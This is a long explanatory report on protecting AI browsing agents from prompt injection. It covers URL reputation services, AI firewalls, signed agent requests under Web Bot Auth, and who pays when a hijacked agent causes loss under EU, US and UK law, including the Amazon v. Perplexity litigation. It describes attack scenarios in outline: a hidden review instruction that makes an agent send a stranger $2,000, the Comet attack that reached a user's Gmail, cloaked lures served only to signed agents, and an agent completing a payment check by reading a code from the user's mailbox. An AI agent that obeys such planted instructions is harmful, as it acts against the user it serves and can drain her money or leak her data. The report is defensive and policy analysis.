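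Employers can be stricter and limit the agent to approved sites. Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommends starting with a short list. If those sites carry no text from outsiders, most attackers have nowhere to plant an injection. However, the agent can't research anything on the open web.

Neither company relies on its reputation service alone. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's agent also uses a separate classifier to scan each page for injections. Microsoft's help page *Browse with Copilot* mentions blocklists for high-risk sites, such as gambling sites, but warns that hidden instructions may affect the agent and recommends watching it closely.

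An agent that runs outside a browser such as Edge or Chrome does not get this protection automatically and has to consult a reputation service itself. In 2024 Google planned to offer its real-time checks to eligible outside developers, but only for non-commercial use, which would not help a small company selling an agent.

### AI firewalls

Content filters scan the text itself instead of relying on the address. Security companies sell some of these filters as AI firewalls, but buyers need to check whose AI each product protects.

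Suppose a visitor to a shop's website types a message designed to make its chatbot promise a full refund. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, sells a filter that examines such messages before they reach the chatbot. According to Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the filter works with any model the shop chooses. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, which describes the same product under a newer name, places it in the reverse proxy, the server that receives visitors' requests on the site's behalf.

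That arrangement protects the shop from its visitors. A filter on incoming prompts does not protect a visitor's agent that reads a hostile review on the shop's pages, because that attack goes from the site to the visitor. Even the shop's chatbot may remain exposed. If it fetches a web page while preparing an answer, the page can reach the model without passing through the filter.

When Cloudflare announced the firewall in 2024, it listed prompt injection among the threats that a proxy could reduce. It treated "excessive agency", in which a model with too few limits takes unauthorised actions, as a matter of managing permissions. The Comet attack involved both problems. A filter might have caught the comment, but if it missed, only limits on the agent could have kept the agent out of Gmail.

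A web filter like those Palo Alto Networks sells can better protect an agent when installed on an employer's gateway, where it can inspect a page before the agent receives it. Even there, the filter cannot determine whether a request to pay $3 is part of the employee's task.

It is hard to say how many injections these products stop, because there are few independent tests of them on ordinary web pages and the sellers are describing their own products. Microsoft trained its filter, Prompt Shields, on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. Other developers can also use the filter, but Microsoft acknowledges that it may miss some attacks. The company says that detecting every injection with certainty is "still an open research challenge".

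Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 participants tried to defeat defences against injection, and it published over 370,000 of their prompts. An independent laboratory could build a better test by running competing filters on those prompts and on harmless pages that quote similar wording, then publishing each product's misses and false alarms. It should also try every prompt on some real agents, to count the attacks that get past both the filter and the agent's own defences.

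### Signing an agent's requests

Websites that want to treat agents differently from other visitors first have to recognise them. A program normally sends its name in the User-Agent field, but any program can send any name. Sites also use network addresses, though many customers of a cloud company may share the same one. A separate password for each pair of agent and site would be more reliable, but there would be too many to manage.

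Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses digital signatures instead. The developer keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature but not to forge one. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the exchange:

1. The developer publishes its public keys at a web address, normally a reserved location on its own domain.
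2. The agent adds three headers to each request. They contain the signature, a description of what it covers and when it expires, and the address of the keys.
3. The website, or the content delivery network in front of it, fetches the keys and stores them for later visits.
4. It checks the signature and then decides what to do with the request. It might admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

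If the site cannot fetch the keys, Meunier and Major recommend treating the request as unverified rather than false, because the developer's server may be down. They also don't want sites to draw any conclusion from a missing signature, since most requests on the web don't have one.

A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that its user wanted the action. If an injection makes an agent buy running shoes, its signature on that order will be as valid as on one the user requested. An attacker can also register a domain, publish keys there and run an agent whose signatures are valid.

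The signature may also cover very little of the request. In its simplest form, it covers only the name of the site and the address of the keys, so anyone who observes one request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A developer can narrow the signature to one page and one type of request. To protect the contents, such as the sum in a payment form, the agent must also add and sign a digest (a short code computed from the contents).

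The standard is unfinished. The IETF set up a working group for it on 23 October 2025, and the group was due to send the main specifications to the IETF's steering group by the end of April 2026, according to its published history. On 1 September 2026, Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers agents acting for a user but excludes identifying that user, rating the reputation of particular bots and detecting bots that do not take part.

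### What honest and hostile sites learn

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists reasons sites might want signatures from bots. A site could use them to limit an agent that makes too many requests, check whether it obeys robots.txt, or admit some bots and refuse others. Sites could then turn scrapers away without planting instructions for them.

Signatures could also help after an attack. If researchers reported that one company's agent was obeying a planted payment instruction, shops could suspend purchases by that agent and keep serving everyone else. Today they would have to guess which visitors were using it.

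A hostile site would receive the same information. If its operator knows that an agent falls for a particular fake licence page, the operator can serve that page only to requests carrying the agent's signature and show a harmless page to everyone else, including crawlers. Cloaking already allows this, but without a signature the attacker has to infer the agent's identity from its behaviour. A related proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let developers publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate, which could help an attacker choose a lure.

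Nottingham's list of uses includes serving different content to bots, such as a shop hiding its prices from them. He expects the practice to be controversial where the bot's operator has not agreed to it, and points out that a bot that looks like an ordinary browser could still see the normal page. Because signing is optional, a developer could have the agent read unfamiliar pages unsigned and sign only when it logs in or pays, at a site the user has chosen.

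Under that compromise, an agent identifies itself to the sites with the best use for its identity, such as shops and payment companies, but not to most pages it merely reads. But Meunier and Major allow a site to refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, and a hostile site could do the same. The harness would need a fixed rule for when to sign, because a hostile site could persuade the model to sign if the model made the decision. Some honest publishers would also refuse unsigned requests, and the agent would then have to identify itself or go without the page.

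### Wrongly blocked visitors

If these services took on a larger role, their mistakes would affect more agents and websites. An error in a shared blocklist can cut a site off from every agent that uses the list, whereas an error by a guard inside an agent interrupts one user's task. Injections are so rare on the open web that most alarms would be false.

Nottingham writes that when a site blocks a network address, it also blocks everyone else who uses that address, sometimes indefinitely, and they have little recourse because they do not know why they were blocked. He also notes the concern that finer control over bots could interfere with accessibility tools and agents acting for individuals.

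Narrower measures would do less damage. A company gateway could remove one suspicious passage, or attach a warning and let the harness disable payments while the agent reads the rest. Blocklist providers could require human review before they list a whole site, and could tell the site's operator which passage caused the listing. Signatures would let a site refuse one misbehaving agent without blocking others.

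### Power in a few hands

A few companies already hold several of these positions. Cloudflare markets products to publishers who want to block AI crawlers, businesses that run AI applications and employers whose staff use AI. Google has a browser, a search index, a reputation service and an agent. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. If sites let such companies decide which agents to admit, a new developer might need a competitor's approval.

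Nottingham reports a worry that all bots might eventually have to authenticate themselves, which would make it harder for new ones to enter the market. Under an earlier draft of its charter, the IETF group was to avoid creating new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter is milder and commits the group to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

Defenders of the protocol can answer that it needs no central authority. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and the agent and the site need no prior agreement. Small developers may benefit, because they could build a reputation under their own name even if they rent network addresses that others have abused. Nottingham adds that some bots are powerful, so weakening sites does not always help the weaker party.

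These answers are good on the protocol but don't address how sites would use it. A small shop has no time to assess hundreds of signed agents and would probably accept its delivery network's default list. The IETF's specification cannot prevent that. Competition authorities could require list owners to publish their criteria and allow appeals, and could bar them from favouring their own agents.

### Reading other people's pages

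A filter has to read a page to judge its text, including private pages such as a user's inbox. Employers that decrypt staff traffic can therefore see personal messages as well as hostile ones. A service that checks only web addresses can protect people while learning less about them, as Google does by using a relay run by Fastly. Fastly can see the user's network address but not which site is being checked, and Google receives part of a hash of the site's address but not the user's network address.

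Stronger protection tends to use more data. Chrome's Enhanced mode can detect sites that Google has not yet confirmed as unsafe, and Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* explains that this mode links data across a signed-in user's Google account. The relay would not solve the problem for page content, because a classifier has to read a message to judge it. Running the classifier on the user's device avoids sending the page to another company, but makes the classifier part of the agent's own defences.

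### Developers who lean on the filter

People sometimes take less care when someone else will bear the consequences, a tendency economists call moral hazard. An agent developer that expects the network to remove injections may spend less on resisting them, especially in the race Lawrence describes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent resists 95% of injections on its own and a network filter independently removes 80% before they arrive, so only 1% succeed. If the developer then relaxes the agent's own defenses and it resists only 80%, 4% succeed, which is nearly as bad as the 5% that would succeed with the original agent and no filter. On pages the filter doesn't cover, such as those an agent reaches from the developer's own servers, the share that succeeds rises from 5% to 20%.

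Microsoft has both a reputation service and a content filter, yet it writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". Its experimental Edge agent could not fill in saved passwords, download files or change a site's permissions, even on approved pages. But Microsoft would bear much of the embarrassment if its own agent failed behind its own filter, while a developer that rents a filter from another company could blame that company.

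A regulator could reduce the temptation by testing each agent with all outside filters switched off and holding the developer accountable for the result. Filters would then reduce the remaining risk, but the agent would still have to meet the same standard without them.

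## Who pays when a hijacked agent causes harm

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a kettle from an online shop and tells it to read the reviews first. One review contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to send $2,000 through her payment app to a stranger's account. The agent sends the money, and the stranger empties the account and disappears.

The stranger committed fraud and owes her the money, but she cannot collect it from the stranger. She could try to recover it from the company that built the agent, the company that trained its model, the shop, the networks that carried the page, or her payment company. If none of them has to pay, she bears the loss.

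No court is known to have decided who pays when a hijacked agent causes harm. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The companies involved are all already subject to rules on defective products, payments, online content or contracts, but the rules that deal most clearly with security flaws mostly do not cover money stolen from users.

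### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were careful. Lawyers long disputed whether its 1985 predecessor applied to software. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It also covers agents offered free of charge if a company supplies them commercially.

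According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. An agent first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if it is later substantially modified, because it would then count as a new product. A routine security update would not be a substantial modification, but an update that lets an agent make payments for the first time might be, if it creates a risk that the developer's original assessment did not foresee.

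A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and a security vulnerability can make it defective. The user would say that an agent shopping for a kettle should not send $2,000 to a stranger because of a review. The developer has several possible replies:

- **The stranger caused the loss.** This would not reduce what the developer owes. The directive specifically covers a third party who exploits a security vulnerability in a defective product.
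- **We warned users about injections.** A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.
- **Nobody could have known about the defect.** Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. However, Greshake and colleagues described these attacks in 2023, and the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered a flaw, not on whether anyone could fix it.
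- **No agent resists every injection.** This is the strongest reply, because the public may not be entitled to expect something that no developer can supply.

The user can answer the last reply by arguing that a developer that can't make its model reliable can still require approval for payments to new recipients. Even if a court accepted that the model would sometimes obey a planted instruction, it might therefore find the agent defective for lacking an ordinary limit on payments. A competitor's safer agent would be useful evidence but wouldn't by itself prove a defect.

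The user would also have some help proving her case. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut this. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only needs to show that a defect was likely and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

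She can also claim against the model developer if its model was a defective component. The two companies can be jointly and severally liable, so she can recover the full amount from either and leave them to split the cost. The model developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the agent's design, for example because the agent developer gave the model unrestricted access to payments. If a volunteer publishes a model outside any commercial activity, a company that builds it into a commercial agent is liable but the volunteer is not.

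### Which losses Europe covers

All of this helps the user only if she suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers: death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. "Pure economic loss", meaning a financial loss that does not result from one of these, does not by itself create liability.

The stolen $2,000 is probably pure economic loss, because a bank balance is a claim against a bank and the transfer did not damage or destroy anything physical. A lawyer could still argue that money is property, since the directive defines neither "property" nor "pure economic loss". If the theft caused medically certified harm to the user's mental health, she might have a claim for that harm and the losses that followed from it, but this would not recover the $2,000.

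The same hidden instruction can therefore lead to very different results depending on what it makes the agent do.

| What the agent does | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| Sends the user's money to a stranger | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes the user's family photographs | Covered, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes files that she uses both privately and for work | Not covered |
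| Sends her private messages to the attacker | Not covered by the directive, though data protection law may give her a claim |
| Turns up a connected heater and damages her furniture | Covered, unless she uses the furniture only for work |

This is an odd way to divide harms from injections. A developer could owe the user the cost of recovering her photographs but nothing for her stolen savings, even if the same missing safeguard caused both. The directive began as a law about physical products that injure people or damage their belongings, and the EU has extended it to data but not to money.

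Companies are in an even weaker position, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. If a company's agent pays a false invoice, the company has to rely on its contracts or on other national law. An insurer that compensates an individual can sometimes take over that person's claim, but the claim is no broader than it was for the individual.

The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so the user in the kettle case could still sue the developer for breach of contract or, where national law allows it, for negligence. But she would lose the directive's advantages, including its rule against excuses based on a third party's conduct, and the result could differ between member states.

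### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates how manufacturers secure products with digital elements, a category that includes browsers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, sending the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including designing products securely, fixing vulnerabilities and supplying security updates throughout a support period.

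The act covers an agent built into a browser, but it may not cover one that a company offers only as an online service. This would be a strange result for the kettle purchase, since the user may not know or care where her agent runs.

The act is also hard to apply to injections. It requires manufacturers to put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this could keep every agent that reads web pages off the European market, because developers know that injections can sometimes succeed against all of them. But the act ties its security requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, so authorities could accept some remaining weakness if the developer has limited its consequences. They have not yet decided how much weakness is acceptable in an agent.

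Regulators enforce the Cyber Resilience Act mainly through corrective orders and fines, neither of which compensates the user. The Act could still help someone suing under the product liability directive. If an agent breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the agent was defective. That would help the user whose photographs were deleted, but not the one who lost only money, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

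### Negligence and product liability in the United States

An American user could sue the agent developer for negligence. She would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her loss. The attacker's crime would not necessarily excuse the developer, because American courts often hold a company liable when it should have foreseen a crime and guarded against it. Developers have published work on prompt injection, so it would be hard for them to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

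The type of loss is again the main obstacle. Most states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially when a contract between the parties could have allocated the risk. American product liability law generally has a similar restriction. The details differ between states, and some make exceptions for professionals and others in a special relationship with the person who lost money. The user's lawyer might argue that an agent with access to her payment app is more like a financial adviser than an ordinary product, but this would be a new argument.

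Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims about a chatbot's design proceed. That case concerned a teenager's death, so the court didn't have to decide whether a chatbot's maker must repay stolen money.

Congress could settle some of these questions. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Classifying the agent as a product would do little for the user in the kettle case unless the law also covered financial losses.

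CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that Comet users filed a proposed class action on 27 November 2026, accusing Perplexity of collecting the addresses of sites they visited after turning collection off. The claims rely on privacy laws, and even if they succeed, they will not establish who pays when an injection makes Comet act against its user.

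### Asking the payment company for a refund

The user's best chance of getting her money back may be to claim it from the company that transferred it. Payment law covers stolen money and doesn't require her to prove that anyone's product was defective. But the result may depend on whether she "authorised" a payment that her own agent made but she never wanted.

In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she did not, her payment provider normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day after she reports it. She can lose some or all of that protection if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The provider cannot refuse a refund merely because its records show a valid login.

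Her consent to the kettle purchase did not cover paying a stranger $2,000. The provider might answer that she gave the agent general authority to use the app, or that giving it this authority was grossly negligent. The outcome should depend partly on how the payment went through. European rules usually require two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, linked to its amount and recipient. If she approved a message on her phone that showed the amount and recipient, she would struggle to deny consent. If the agent completed the check alone by reading a code from her mailbox, as in the Comet attack, she would have a much better case.

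A similar question arises under American law, though the wording differs. Under federal rules for electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The consumer's loss is usually limited to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen means of access within two business days, but it can be much higher if she waits.

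The user would say that the stranger initiated the transfer by taking control of her agent. The payment company could reply that the agent was her tool, so she initiated the transfer herself. It could also rely on an exception for people whom the consumer has given the means of access, such as a friend with her card and code. But that exception covers people, and an agent is software. Even if the agent's developer counts as the person, the developer didn't decide to send the money either. The rules don't clearly resolve this.

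The UK has gone further by requiring banks and other payment companies, since October 2024, to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into authorising a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally. The rule still may not cover prompt injection, because the attacker deceives the agent rather than the customer.

A refund rule would also give payment companies a reason to confirm unusual transfers with the customer. However, a company might instead refuse all payments from agents, including purchases that users want. Cryptocurrency payments are another gap, because there is often no bank or card company to return the money.

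### The shop that displayed the review

The shop displayed the hidden instruction but did not write it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's content isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it has to act quickly once it finds out. The same law bars governments from imposing on these companies a general duty to monitor everything they store.

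The act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to. A hidden instruction to steal a shopper's money would probably qualify because it is part of an attempted fraud, but an employer's "I AM A BOT" line probably would not. Cases between these two are harder, such as a review with hidden text that makes agents recommend a product. Such a review might break consumer protection law if a seller wrote it, but the shop may be unable to tell who did.

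If nobody had reported the review, the shop would probably not owe the user compensation for having stored it. The shop would lose its exemption from liability if a security researcher had sent a notice quoting the hidden text and showing where it was, and the shop had done nothing for a month. Even then, it would be liable only if a national law required it to prevent the user's loss or to pay for it.

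A shop does not lose the exemption merely because it searches for hidden instructions in good faith. This removes much of the discouragement that the Prodigy ruling created for American online services in the 1990s. But if the shop learns of illegal text during the search, it has to remove that text.

American shops have stronger protection. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996, partly in response to Prodigy. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it generally applies even after the service has received a complaint. A claim that the shop should have removed the stranger's review would therefore probably fail, even if a researcher had warned the shop.

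Neither law gives a shop the same protection for text it wrote itself. This matters because website operators write many injections themselves. If the shop had hidden an instruction to buy its most expensive kettle, the user could sue it over its own conduct, and consumer protection authorities could also act.

An agent developer might also invoke Section 230 by arguing that the harm came from a stranger's review. The user would answer that she is suing over the agent's design and the payment it made, not over the publication of the review. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* in 2021, when it allowed a claim about the design of a Snapchat feature. That ruling would help the user, but it did not concern an agent.

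The product liability directive adds little to the case against the shop. It does not treat information as a product, so the review cannot be a defective product. Online marketplaces are sometimes liable for goods sold by others, but the kettle was not defective.

### The companies that carried the page

The user has an even weaker claim against her internet provider. The EU exempts companies that merely transmit data from liability, as long as they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its contents. A separate exemption for temporary copies usually covers content delivery networks, but they must remove a copy quickly in certain cases, such as when they learn that a court has ordered its removal. In the United States, Section 230 protects many of these companies as well as websites.

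A company that sells protection against injections has made a different promise, which is to stop them. Suppose the agent developer had bought a filter that missed the review. The European Union's product liability directive takes a product's purpose into account, so a product meant to prevent damage can be defective because it fails to do so, like a smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire. A missed injection doesn't always prove a defect, especially if the seller said that some would get through. The user also still has the problem that she lost only money.

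The agent developer may have a better claim against the filter company under their contract, depending on whether the company promised a particular detection rate and how much it agreed to pay for missing it. A refund of the subscription fee would not cover many users' losses, which is another reason for the developer not to treat a filter as a substitute for its own payment limits.

### What a contract can change

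The agent developer's terms of service might make the user responsible for everything the agent does, or limit compensation to the fees she has paid. Such a term could decide an American negligence or contract claim, though courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. In the EU, unfair terms do not bind consumers, and no contract can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the product liability directive. The terms may therefore protect the developer better against the claim over the $2,000 than against the claim over deleted photographs.

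A user's own carelessness can also reduce what she recovers. The directive gives the example of a user who fails to install a security update. It is less clear how a court should treat someone who approves a payment without reading the message. The developer could call this negligence, but a product has to be safe for foreseeable behaviour, including lapses of attention. Such lapses are easy to foresee when an agent asks for approval fifty times a day.

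If the user had been buying the kettle for her employer, the employer would be the deployer. The employer, rather than its staff, would normally bear the loss unless an employee had done something seriously wrong. It would then have to rely on its contract with the agent developer to recover the money. A large employer can negotiate for compensation or insist on payment limits. A small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so it may have less protection than a consumer and no more bargaining power.

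A deployer may also owe money to its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved an ordinary error rather than an attack, and it doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make it difficult for a company to deny responsibility for an agent it provides to its customers.

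The user may also have broken the shop's terms. Amazon's conditions, for example, include rules for customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. If a shop had forbidden agents, it could cite the breach in its defence against the user's claim, or close her account. The breach would not affect whether the agent was defective.

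### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop could avoid some of these disputes by keeping agents out. Amazon has tried to do this by suing Perplexity, the maker of Comet. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

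Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a precedent that helped Amazon, the Ninth Circuit decided that a platform could withdraw another company's permission to enter its systems, even if users had shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents. On 9 March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court considered Amazon's permission necessary, regardless of what customers had allowed.

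The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the technical basis for the decision:

1. The customer's browser, which runs on her own computer, fetches the page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.
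4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is her tool. It was also reluctant to read a criminal law so broadly that customers might become criminals for using an agent.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

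The decision removed one way of excluding agents, but shops still have others. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could regulate access through its terms with customers. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor lists interference with contracts and a form of trespass to property among the possible claims.

Amazon has since relied more on contracts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September, with a message that unauthorised agents violate the terms its customers have accepted. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage, so it cannot see them.

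Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a judge dismissed some claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the assistant connected to Amazon, so a version that connects differently could lead to a different result.

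There are good arguments for and against giving website operators a right to exclude agents. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, accepts that they need to keep out hostile visitors. But he expects them to claim more control than they need, and he worries that ordinary people could break contracts just by visiting sites whose rules they haven't read. A shop might also cite security when its real concern is that agents ignore advertisements. Perplexity accused Amazon of this, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

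### What the Amazon ruling means for the stolen money

Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant posed security risks, but the appeals court did not decide whether the assistant was safe or who pays if someone hijacks it. The law firm ZwillGen emphasises that the decision leaves open whether a developer could be responsible for its agent's actions under negligence law or on another basis.

The payment company in the kettle case might still use the court's reasoning to argue that if the agent is the user's tool when it visits a shop, it is also her tool when it pays a stranger. But the court limited its decision to "access" under the anti-hacking laws, and the assistant it considered was following its user's instructions. An agent that follows a stranger's instructions raises a different question about who is using the tool.

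The ruling could also affect how developers build agents. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that they avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. This may reduce the legal risk from shops, but it does not protect users from injections such as the Comet attack, which worked through the user's own browser.

### NIST's work on agent security

Courts often look at accepted industry practice when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, but there is little accepted practice for AI agents yet. On 8 January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) asked the public for information about the security of AI agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already demonstrated that attackers can hijack agents. NIST also pointed to its earlier guidance, including a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems and a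 general framework for managing AI risks.

CIO Dive reports that NIST gave companies, researchers and the public 60 days to send examples and recommendations based on their experience of building and using agents. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a version of Perplexity's response and draws on the company's work with millions of users. That experience is valuable, but Perplexity also has an interest in how courts and regulators come to define reasonable security.

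The request does not assign legal duties to developers, deployers or websites. NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's division of roles has no legal force. Such guidance could still influence a negligence case. If NIST recommended that agents get separate approval for payments to new recipients, the user could ask why her agent's developer had not followed the recommendation. A developer that had followed it could cite that in its defence.
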